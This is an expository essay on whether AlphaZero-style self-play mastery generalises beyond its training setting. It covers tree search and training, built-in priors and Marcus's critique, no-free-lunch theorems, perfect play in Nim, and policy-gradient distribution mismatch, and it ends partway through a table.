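# Learning from scratch versus built-in priors: does mastery through self-play generalise?

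## How a program masters a game by playing itself

In self-play, a program trains by playing against copies of itself, or alongside them in cooperative games. The best-known program trained this way is AlphaZero, introduced by the AI company DeepMind in 2017, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and the board game Go. AlphaZero learned *tabula rasa*, or from a clean slate, starting from random settings with no human games to imitate and no earlier training. Its designers supplied little beyond the rules of each game.

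This success bears on the old question in artificial intelligence of how much a learner needs before it starts a task. Some researchers take AlphaZero as evidence that it needs almost nothing. Others reply that the program showed its strength in the setting where it had trained, and that such mastery may fail when the starting position, opponent, partner or rules change. They think general competence requires a *prior*, meaning anything that favours some solutions before the learner has data from the task. Designers can build a prior into the program, or the program can carry one over from past experience.

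The disagreement is unresolved, but investors have backed one side. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the start-up, valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the same methods that DeepMind used for its game-playing programs. David Silver, one of the start-up's cofounders, is the lead author of the AlphaZero papers.

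### Reinforcement learning in brief

AlphaZero learns by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. The program faces a *state*, which in chess is the position on the board and facts such as which side may still castle. It chooses an *action*, here a legal move, and the state changes. Sometimes it receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome. In AlphaZero's games the only reward comes at the end and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss.

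A *policy* assigns a probability to every available action in each state. The *value* of a state is the average final reward when the players follow their policies from that state. A chess position with a value of 0.2 might lead to 20 wins and 80 draws in a hundred games, or to 60 wins and 40 losses.

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that already carry labels, such as photographs marked "dog" or "cat". Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, stresses that a reinforcement learner has no such examples and generates the states it learns from through its own actions. This creates a dilemma, which Plaat illustrates with a newcomer to a neighbourhood who has found one route to the supermarket. The newcomer can take that route every time and learn nothing about the other streets (exploitation), or spend effort trying those streets in the hope of finding a shorter route (exploration).

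The *training distribution* is how often each situation occurs during training. A program that always starts from the same position and plays well from there will meet some kinds of position millions of times and other kinds never. *Generalisation* is competence in situations that training did not contain, so measuring it requires test situations kept out of training. In an experiment in *Diversifying AI* (2023), for example, AlphaZero played training games from 36 positions in a set of hard chess puzzles, and the researchers then tested it on the remaining 17.

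Even an ordinary match requires some generalisation, because chess and Go have far too many positions for any training run to visit or a table to list. AlphaZero therefore uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. As Plaat explains, there are far fewer weights than possible positions, so the network cannot hold a separate entry for each position. It has to estimate the value of unseen positions from the ones it has seen. AlphaZero clearly does this well in its usual games, and the dispute is over how far the ability extends.

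### The training loop

AlphaZero's network takes a position *s* and returns a list of move probabilities **p** and a number *v* that estimates the final result. The learned functions that produce these outputs are called the *policy network* and the *value network*, although AlphaZero uses one network for both. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program improves this network.

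Training begins with random weights, so the network's first outputs carry no information and the first games are close to random. The results are still valid, because the rules determine who wins. Everything the network later learns about good play comes from results like these.

To choose each move in a self-play game, the program runs a *tree search* (Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS), which looks ahead from the current position. A search consists of many *simulations*, 800 per move in AlphaZero's training. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At every step along the line it takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

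Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

N is the move's visit count, the number of earlier simulations that took it from this position, and ΣN is the total over all moves there. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move. Q is the average value returned by earlier simulations that took the move. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The term after the plus sign is large for moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so the choice depends increasingly on Q.

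The rule comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program passes the value *v* back along the line, updating N and Q at every move. The value changes sign at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other (*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, 2020). In the version that *Chess AI* (2021) presents, c grows with the logarithm of the visits. With the settings in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, 800 simulations add only about 0.04 to c.

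A small search with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose c is 1 and the player to move has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the policy network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1, every one through B returns −0.1, and every one through C returns 0.5. (In a real search the returned values vary as the tree deepens.) C is then the best move, and the network has given it too low a probability. Every Q starts at zero. At the first simulation all three scores are zero, and the search breaks the tie by choosing A, the move with the highest P. The table shows some of the later simulations.

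| Simulation | Visits so far (A, B, C) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.383 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.446 | 0.160 | 0.173 | A |
| 9 | 7, 1, 0 | 0.312 | 0.324 | 0.283 | B |
| 11 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.311 | 0.216 | 0.316 | C |
| 12 | 8, 2, 1 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.666 | C |
| 20 | 8, 2, 9 | 0.391 | 0.336 | 0.544 | C |

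At simulation 11, C's score is 0 + 0.1 × √10 / 1 = 0.316 and A's is 0.1 + 0.6 × √10 / 9 = 0.311, so C gets its first visit. That visit returns 0.5, and C has the highest score in every later simulation. After 20 simulations, A, B and C have 8, 2 and 10 visits. Dividing these counts by 20 gives the *search probabilities* **π** = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), a clear improvement on the network's (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

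A search of moderate length can also fail to correct a bad enough estimate from the network. If the network in the example had given C a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, with the difference going to A, the search would have run more than 200 simulations before trying C once. To counter this during training, AlphaZero adds random noise to P at the root of the tree (the current position). In AlphaGo Zero, the noise made up a quarter of the mixture, enough that any move might be tried.

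After the search, the program picks a move. In training it picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, so that games differ; in matches it plays the most visited move. When a training game ends, the program stores each position as a triple (*s*, **π**, *z*), where *z* is the final result from the viewpoint of the player to move.

The stored triples then serve as examples for the network. A standard procedure called gradient descent changes the weights θ in small steps so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

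l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network had valued the position above at 0.1 and the player went on to win, this part would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The middle part measures the mismatch between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. In the example it is −(0.4 log 0.6 + 0.1 log 0.3 + 0.5 log 0.1), or about 1.48. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.94 if the network reproduced the search probabilities exactly. The last part penalises large weights, which discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in the data. Its c is a small constant, unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

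The updated network guides the next games, and the cycle repeats. The program improves because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone, and the network is trained to match them. A better network then makes the next search stronger. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

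Search remains important after training. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale when it used search, and at 3,055 when it played its network's most probable move without looking ahead. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

The source of the loop's training data matters most for the question of brittleness. The loss covers only positions that occur in self-play games, weighted by how often they occur, and every game starts from the same position. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes this as an inefficient use of computing time, since long games must repeatedly begin from the empty board. Using a single starting position also limits variety. Random move choice and noise make the games differ, but the program still sees only positions it can reach from that start against one kind of opponent.

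### What the loop achieved

AlphaGo Zero came first. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first day of training. Self-play can therefore outdo imitation, but this comparison doesn't show whether human games would have been a useful starting point for self-play.

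AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm but began from human games, and a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master also relied on handcrafted inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human data. Still, the result does not support the idea that human knowledge raises the level a program can ultimately reach at a given game.

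AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. In 100-game matches in 2017, it beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, 60–40. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reported a fuller evaluation, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Training for chess took about nine hours on thousands of specialised processors.

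The same algorithm learned all three games, but the researchers trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each one. No single trained program could play all three, and nothing learned in chess helped with Go.

In the 2018 paper, the researchers tested AlphaZero's breadth by starting its games against Stockfish from the most popular human openings instead of the normal first position. AlphaZero won the match from every opening, and Silver and colleagues infer that it had mastered "a wide spectrum of chess play". That seems fair, but the paper also reports that AlphaZero had found the common openings on its own and played them frequently in training, so the test started from positions it already knew. A harder test would use positions that self-play seldom or never reaches. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaZero*, cautiously presents the program as a step towards flexible systems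 and describes existing ones as "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

### The argument for priors and its rival

The case that general competence needs built-in knowledge or past experience has four premises:

1. Clean-slate self-play in one fixed setting yields great strength in that setting.
2. That strength does not imply competence from other starting conditions.
3. Priors or past experience would supply what is missing.
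4. Nothing else would supply it, so general competence needs them.

The matches against Stockfish, Elmo and AlphaGo Zero are good evidence that self-play produces great strength in a fixed setting. A single program that plays superbly from its usual start and badly from another would be enough to show that this strength need not carry over. In practice, it matters more how common and how severe such failures are. Some prior may well help in some game, but concluding that general competence needs priors would also require showing that no other remedy exists.

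Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects that stronger claim. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports a July 2026 speech in which he argued that building human knowledge into AI holds the field back in the long run, and that agents should discover regularities for themselves. His proposal, however, is for agents that keep learning from their own actions, observations and rewards while in use, not for self-play from a single position. Such agents would meet far more variety than AlphaZero did.

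A rival explanation of brittleness is that the training was too narrow. If every game begins from one position, against one kind of opponent, nothing in the loss improves play in other situations, so we should expect the program to be weak there. On this account, starting from scratch does not cause the brittleness. The same learner, starting with the same random weights, would become competent in other settings if it trained in a wide enough range of them. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) found this pattern when it tested AlphaZero on a small board with one blocked square. AlphaZero failed when the block moved, but played perfectly once training had included more than one place for it.

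Both explanations predict that a narrowly trained program without built-in priors will fail when conditions change, so listing more such failures cannot decide between them. An experiment can help decide by changing one factor and holding the other fixed, either widening the training of a learner with no added priors or adding priors to a learner whose training stays narrow. If wider training alone restores competence, built-in priors are not necessary for competence in that game.

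A defender of priors could still reply that whoever widens the training must decide what to vary, and may use knowledge of what will change in the test. For example, a designer who expects the block to move in the test would naturally move it during training. Whether that choice counts as built-in knowledge depends on how strictly one defines learning from scratch.

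## What counts as a clean slate

DeepMind presented its self-taught Go program as a fresh start. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described superhuman performance "with no human input" as a long-standing ambition of AI research, and the scientific paper's title used the phrase "without human knowledge". Cohen-Solal (2026) also called a paper *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*. Such a program starts with random weights, but people wrote the rest of it before the first game. The dispute over priors is partly about how much of what they wrote should count as a prior.

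### What AlphaZero had before its first game

Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge AlphaZero used. The most important item is a perfect simulator of the game. During the tree search, the simulator produces the position that follows each move, detects the end of the game and scores the result. The search therefore never contains an illegal move or a wrong final score, however bad the network is at first.

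The network also suits board games. It is *convolutional*, meaning it applies the same small set of weights at every point of the board, so a pattern learned in one corner carries over to the others. Its input is a stack of *planes*, grids of the same size as the board. In chess, twelve planes mark the pieces, one for each type on each side, and two mark repetitions of the position. The input contains these 14 planes for each of the last eight positions, plus seven for the player's colour, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress, for a total of 119. Castling and repetition have their own planes because the designers knew that the rules of chess refer to them.

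The output follows the rules as well. For each of the 64 squares, the network gives a probability to 73 kinds of move: 56 along a line (up to seven squares in eight directions), eight knight's moves, and nine promotions of a pawn to something other than a queen. The program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. The designers also capped the length of games, and they scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves. (A lower noise parameter concentrates the noise on fewer moves.)

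| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19 × 19 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
| Input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves in the output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Noise parameter | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The list of domain knowledge leaves out the tree search, presumably because Silver and colleagues regard it as general-purpose. But DeepMind had tuned the search settings for AlphaGo Zero, using a network from a preliminary run. AlphaZero reused those settings in all three games, so even the chess program started with a few numbers drawn from experience with Go.

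Stockfish, the chess program AlphaZero defeated, scored positions with handcrafted features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It had a carefully tuned opening book, a table of perfect moves for every position with six pieces or fewer, and chess-specific rules for deciding which lines to skip. AlphaZero had none of these, and it learned without human games. It also examined far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied on its learned evaluations to compensate.

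The designers' choice of move encoding mattered little. When Silver and colleagues replaced the planes with a flat list of moves in chess and shogi, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical. However, *WallZero* (2026) cites later studies in which game-specific input features sped up training in Go and features based on strategy improved play in chess. It seems that many encodings are good enough for superhuman play, but that a better one still helps.

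The network's design strongly affected how well the program played. For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. A *residual* network, whose design lets signals bypass some layers, added more than 600 Elo points over the older convolutional design. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because the merged network was faster to compute. A player with a 600-point lead should score about 97% against the weaker player. People designed both improvements, though neither contains any knowledge of Go.

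### More for AlphaGo Zero, less for MuZero

AlphaGo Zero had built-in knowledge of the symmetries of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the rules, so every position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, and during the search it rotated or reflected positions at random before the network evaluated them. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward. AlphaZero didn't use the symmetries even for Go, and it still won its match against AlphaGo Zero, though it trained on larger batches of positions. Using the symmetries may therefore have reduced the data AlphaGo Zero needed without raising the level it could reach.

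MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, removed a bigger piece of built-in knowledge, the simulator inside the search, and replaced it with a model that the program learns (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One learned function turns the observed board into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that has no prescribed meaning and need not resemble a board. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move and returns the next hidden state and any reward. A third gives the move probabilities and value for a hidden state. The search runs entirely on hidden states. In training, the program follows the moves of a stored game for five steps and adjusts all three functions together so that their predictions match the search probabilities and rewards recorded there.

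MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, so a program can reach superhuman strength without exact rules in its search. But MuZero still received the list of legal moves in the current position and the result of the game. It also kept the convolutional design and the board planes. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues used their knowledge of the drawing rules to lengthen the input history from eight positions to 100, so that the model could predict draws correctly.

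### Marcus's objection and the reply to it

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that DeepMind overstated its case. He treats cognition as a function of four variables, f(a, r, k, e): innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero and keep *a* to a bare minimum, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. The AlphaGo programs and AlphaZero are far from this, because programmers built in the tree search, the convolution, the board and the rules. Even leaving Go's symmetries out of the chess program was a human decision based on knowledge of chess.

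Marcus compares these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. That system had no rules, game-specific encoding, symmetries or tree search. Marcus suspects it would have failed at Go, and infers that the later programs owe part of their strength to the extra structure. On this reading, those programs show the value of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

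Marcus had no experiment to support the suspicion, but MuZero's results provide some support. When Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search from MuZero and trained it on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with a standard method, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They also note that methods that don't plan with a model were far behind in chess and Go.

The claim that AlphaZero learned *tabula rasa* is best defended by the definition in the 2018 paper, where Silver and colleagues use the term to mean "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". As evidence, they cite one algorithm's success in several games. By that definition tree search and convolution do not count against the claim, because neither contains advice about how to play. Convolution even fits chess rather badly. It assumes that what holds in one place holds elsewhere and that nearby points matter most,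 but a pawn may advance two squares only from its first position, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero used a convolutional network for chess anyway. It also had little built in compared with Stockfish, which draws on centuries of chess expertise.

Marcus grants that AlphaZero's generic machinery may be enough for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, but doubts that it extends much further. *Student of Games* (2021) gives one example that supports his doubt. AlphaZero could not play poker, in which players must conceal private information. The Student of Games algorithm plays chess, Go and poker, but it needed added game-theoretic reasoning to handle poker.

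Marcus also predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would need more innate machinery than either kind of program had alone. MuZero, which set a new record across 57 Atari games, partly supports this prediction. It uses search and a learned model, which the Atari system lacked, but it needs less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero.

Marcus is right that AlphaZero was never a blank slate, but that doesn't show that more built-in knowledge would make programs more general. Marcus calls his argument for this second claim the weaker one, and says that nobody had searched systematically for innate knowledge that helps across many kinds of problem.

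### Why every learner needs some bias

Part of the disagreement comes from the word *prior*, which covers several things. A *Bayesian prior* is a probability distribution over hypotheses that a learner starts with and updates as data arrive. An *inductive bias* is any tendency to extrapolate from data in one way rather than another. A Bayesian prior can supply one, but so can convolution, which doesn't specify any probabilities. *Innate knowledge* is content present before learning, such as the fact that bishops move diagonally. *Past experience* is a source of the other three. For example, AlphaGo Master began self-play with weights trained on human games.

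The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that no learner can do without inductive bias, and simple counting proves it. If a learner must label ten positions as won or lost and has seen the correct labels for seven, there are 2³ = 8 ways to label the other three. The next position is a win in exactly four of them, so if all eight are equally likely, no method can beat a coin toss. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form. With *n* inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observed cases, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give any particular output at an unseen input. If these functions are equally likely, each output has a probability of 1/k, whatever the learner has observed.

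Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 fits the three observations equally well and maps 0 to 9. Only a preference from outside the data favours the simpler function.

AlphaZero's network gives good estimates for positions it has never seen, so it must have a useful bias, which starting from random weights did not remove. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that language models are more likely to generate simple sequences, even when their weights are random. They also rearranged tables of data, including data on airline delays, into images and trained convolutional networks designed for vision on them. The networks generalised well, although the data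 had no spatial structure.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that people are wrong to take the theorems as evidence that each domain needs its own expert knowledge. The coin-toss result assumes that every possible problem is equally likely. Real problems share a great deal of simple structure, so one flexible learner that prefers simple solutions can handle many of them.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner cannot get its bias from past experience alone, because learning from earlier problems what the next one will be like is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to every input. Each day brings a test, and only the creatures that respond correctly survive. If every possible set of responses is equally common at the start, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth,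 so evolution can only build on a population that is already biased.

An exact simulator is a stronger prior than it looks, because it makes the theorem less restrictive for games in one respect. The labels seen in the ten-position example give no information about the other positions, but the rules of chess tie the value of a position to the values of the positions one move later. A search with an exact simulator can therefore find a forced win in a position unlike any in training. The theorem still applies to the network's estimates, but the search can partly replace them with calculation.

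If *prior* includes every inductive bias, it is trivially true that general competence needs priors, and AlphaZero is not a counterexample. The real dispute is about which priors a learner needs and how many.

### Three hard cases

Convolution is built-in structure, but it is hardly knowledge of Go, since the same design also works for photographs. Marcus thinks it is essential and would be "astonished" if a variant without convolution or a substitute learned Go as well in comparable time. Ebtekar and colleagues note that in image recognition, convolutional networks have largely given way to designs with even weaker built-in structure, in line with Sutton's view that built-in human ideas lose out in the long run.

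The rules play two roles, which MuZero helps to separate. They define the task, which every learner needs, because a game where any move is allowed and nobody can win is not chess. They can also serve as a simulator for planning, a real advantage that MuZero works without. A human beginner gets the rules too, as Marcus would agree, but can learn them from an explanation, whereas a programmer has to write them into AlphaZero.

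A designer's choice of training tasks is the hardest to classify, because it leaves the network and the search untouched yet determines what the program learns. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites work by Trudeau and Bowling in which always starting self-play from the initial position weakened training on important positions deep in the game. Marcus would count starting some games elsewhere as innate machinery, since he includes even a teacher's choice of curriculum. A more useful test is whether the procedure would work unchanged in another game. Generating starting positions by playing random legal moves requires only the rules, whereas using positions that a grandmaster picked for their difficulty brings in expert judgement, even if the program never sees a human move.

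### A general algorithm and a general agent

The evidence for AlphaZero's generality concerns its algorithm, the procedure that turns a set of rules into a strong player. Each agent it produces, a trained network combined with search, is far more limited. A network trained on shogi cannot process a Go position, because its input planes and list of moves fit only shogi.

A study of altered chess rules shows the same division even between nearly identical games. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to examine nine variants. One forbids castling, another lets pawns move sideways, and another lets players capture their own pieces. The researchers trained a new network from random weights for each variant, using a million steps and the same settings every time. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*,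 a later article on the project, confirms the procedure.

The new agents made full use of the new rules. In the sideways-pawn variant, sideways moves made up 12% of all moves, and AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is normally a bad trade in chess. Built-in piece values from ordinary chess would have misled it there. These variants had no strong players to compare the agents with, so Tomašev and colleagues relied on Kramnik's assessment of the games and assumed that the agents were about as strong as AlphaZero is at ordinary chess.

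The study is good evidence that the algorithm can learn new rules if it is retrained, but it doesn't show how an already trained agent would handle them, because the researchers did not report testing the ordinary chess network on any of the variants. They could have tested it on chess without castling, which uses the same board and pieces and only removes a move. A human grandmaster can play that game immediately, as two did in London in December 2019.

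## Playing perfectly from one position and playing perfectly from all

The second premise in the case for priors is that great strength from one starting position does not imply competence from others. This is logically correct, because a player can have a perfect strategy for one start and still blunder in other positions that the same rules allow. How much this matters for a program like AlphaZero depends on which positions it reaches in training and how well its network evaluates the rest.

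### Two standards of perfect play

Mathematicians distinguish several degrees of solving a game. An *ultra-weak* solution establishes only who wins with best play. Chomp, for example, has an ultra-weak solution. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything above and to the right, and whoever takes the bottom-left corner loses. If the second player could always win, they would have a winning reply even when the first player opened by removing only the top-right square. But the first player could have opened with that reply, since it removes the top-right square too. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, though the argument doesn't provide one.

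A *weak* solution is a strategy that secures the best achievable result from the initial position against any opponent. A *strong* solution gives a best move in every position that legal play can reach.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) apply the same distinction to learning programs. Their *champion* gets optimal results from the standard start, often by steering the game into positions it knows, while their *expert* finds a best move in any legal position. They compare the champion to a fighter who is hopeless in the jungle but never loses, because he can always force the fight onto open savanna. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) defines the two standards exactly for the game of Nim and calls them *weak mastery* and *strong mastery*. In plain terms, a player with weak mastery is *optimal from the start*, and one with strong mastery is *optimal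 everywhere*.

Nobody has shown that AlphaZero meets either standard at chess. It lost 6 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, so it does not play perfectly even from the starting position, unless that position is lost for one side. But it is trained to win from that position, so Zhou and Riis find it unsurprising that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, can struggle with composed chess problems.

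### A board that needs only one good move

In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn, a player must take one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Zhou and Riis use a board with one heap of 2 and N heaps of 1. If N is 100, the first player should remove both counters from the heap of 2, leaving 100 single counters. Each move then removes one counter, so the opponent takes the 99th and the first player takes the 100th and wins.

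With N = 99, the same opening loses because it leaves 99 single counters, and the opponent takes the first and the last. The winning move is to remove one counter from the heap of 2, which leaves 100 single counters with the opponent to move. Riis proves that on every board of this kind, the only winning move is to take both counters from the heap of 2 if N is even and one of them if N is odd. To play all of these boards correctly, a player has to work out the *parity* of N (whether it is odd or even).

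This follows from a general rule for Nim. The *nim-sum* of a position is the sum of its heap sizes in binary, added without carrying, so that each column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The player to move is losing exactly when the nim-sum is zero. For a heap of 2 (binary 10) and 100 heaps of 1, the nim-sum is binary 10, and the player can make it zero by emptying the large heap. With 99 heaps of 1, the nim-sum is binary 11, and the only move that makes it zero is reducing the large heap to 1.

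A learner that starts every game at N = 100 never needs this rule. It has to learn one opening move, and after that move all its choices are equivalent. Legal play from the same start can reach 3 × 2¹⁰⁰ positions, about 4 × 10³⁰, if we count which heaps are left. In 2¹⁰⁰ of them the heap of 2 is still intact, and the right move depends on parity. One of these is the board with N = 99, which arises if the first player opens by mistakenly taking a single counter. The second player then needs a different winning move. A self-play program plays both sides, so to be optimal everywhere it must handle both boards.

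A shortcut that avoids counting shows how closely a rule can depend on the starting position. While the heap of 2 is intact, every earlier move must have taken a single counter. From N = 100, the first player therefore always faces an even number of single counters and the second player an odd number. If the program's input recorded who moved first, the rule "first player takes two, second player takes one" would always be right from N = 100 and always wrong from N = 99. Riis defines even strong mastery relative to specified starting positions and the player's role.

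### Why one start leaves so much open

The Nim board is an extreme example of how a strategy can be perfect from one position without being perfect from all. A *minimax strategy* from a starting position s₀ guarantees the best result that a player can force from there. To check the guarantee, we must consider every move the opponent might make, but only the move the strategy prescribes on each of the player's turns. The strategy can therefore prescribe any move in positions that the player could reach only by departing from it, without affecting the guarantee.

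The positions a fixed strategy never reaches can easily be the majority. In a game with ten legal moves at every turn, where each side moves three times and no two sequences lead to the same position, the first player could face 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 different decisions. A player who follows a fixed strategy can face only 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 of them. The strategy can be perfect from the starting position whatever it does in the other 99%, and that share grows as the game gets longer.

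Playing perfectly from the starting position is an even weaker standard in games that are drawn with best play. A tic-tac-toe player who never loses meets it, even if they miss a win whenever the opponent blunders.

Game theorists have a stricter requirement, called *subgame perfection*. A subgame is the rest of the game from some position onwards. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. It is subgame perfect if the strategies also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players would never enter. Suppose both sides in the Nim example always remove both counters from the heap of 2. At N = 100 this is an equilibrium, since the first player wins whatever the second player does. But it isn't subgame perfect, because in the subgame with the heap of 2 and 99 single counters, the second player would lose from a winning position.

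A program can, in principle, meet both standards. In a finite game without chance or hidden information, working backwards from the final positions and choosing a best move each time produces a strategy that is optimal from every position. For a single learner in a fixed environment, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that one policy can be optimal from all starting states at once. A program with enough capacity could therefore play well from other positions without playing any worse from its usual start, though training only from that start does little to encourage this.

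Riis describes two strategies that win from many boards without the nim-sum. If the heaps come in equal pairs, the second player can copy every move on the matching heap and will take the last counter. The other strategy gives what Riis calls *restoration mastery*. When the opponent has just moved from a board with nim-sum zero, the player only has to find a reply that cancels the change. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 have nim-sum zero. If the opponent reduces the 5 to a 4, only the last binary digit of that heap changes, and reducing the 3 to a 2 changes the same digit in the other heap, which restores the nim-sum to zero. A player can win whole games by looking at one change at a time. However, the rule gives no opening move. Riis shows that a player who takes one counter whenever the rule doesn't apply will lose from a single heap of 2, where taking both counters wins immediately.

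### What learning theory can guarantee

Learning theory has a similar gap between one start and all starts. *Policy-gradient* methods improve a policy by changing its action probabilities in small steps, each in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Agarwal and colleagues study when these methods are guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy. Their theorems apply to self-play only by analogy, because they cover one learner in a fixed environment, and AlphaZero trains its policy to match search results rather than by policy gradient.

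The theory discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. Let d(s) be the share of its discounted time that the current policy spends in state s during training. In the simplest case, where the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state, the gradient for action a in state s is

d(s) · Q(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here Q(s, a) is the average total reward after taking action a in state s. If training never reaches a state, d(s) is zero there, so nothing improves the policy in that state.

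Performance in a test depends on a different set of states. A lemma that Agarwal and colleagues take from a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford expresses how far a policy π falls short of an optimal policy π*:

V* − V = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d*(s) · Σₐ π*(a|s) · A(s, a)

V* and V are the values of the optimal policy and π, and A(s, a) is how much better action a is than π's average choice in s. The weight d*(s) is the share of time that the *optimal* policy spends in s. Mistakes in states that good play visits therefore count in the test, even if training never visited those states to correct them.

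The *distribution mismatch coefficient* connects the two. If μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts in s, the coefficient is the largest value of d*(s)/μ(s) over all states, which mathematicians write as ‖d*/μ‖∞. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

V* − V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · ‖d*/μ‖∞ · G

where G measures how much improvement the gradient still indicates. Training drives G towards zero, but a small G means little if the coefficient is huge.

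Suppose there are four states, A to D, and γ is ½. The optimal policy goes from A to B to C to D and stays in D. Starting from A, it spends ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ of its discounted time in A, B, C and D. The table compares training that nearly always starts in A with training that starts equally often in each state.

| State | d* | μ, mostly A | Ratio | μ, uniform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
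| B | 0.250 | 0.01 | 25.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.01 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.01 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

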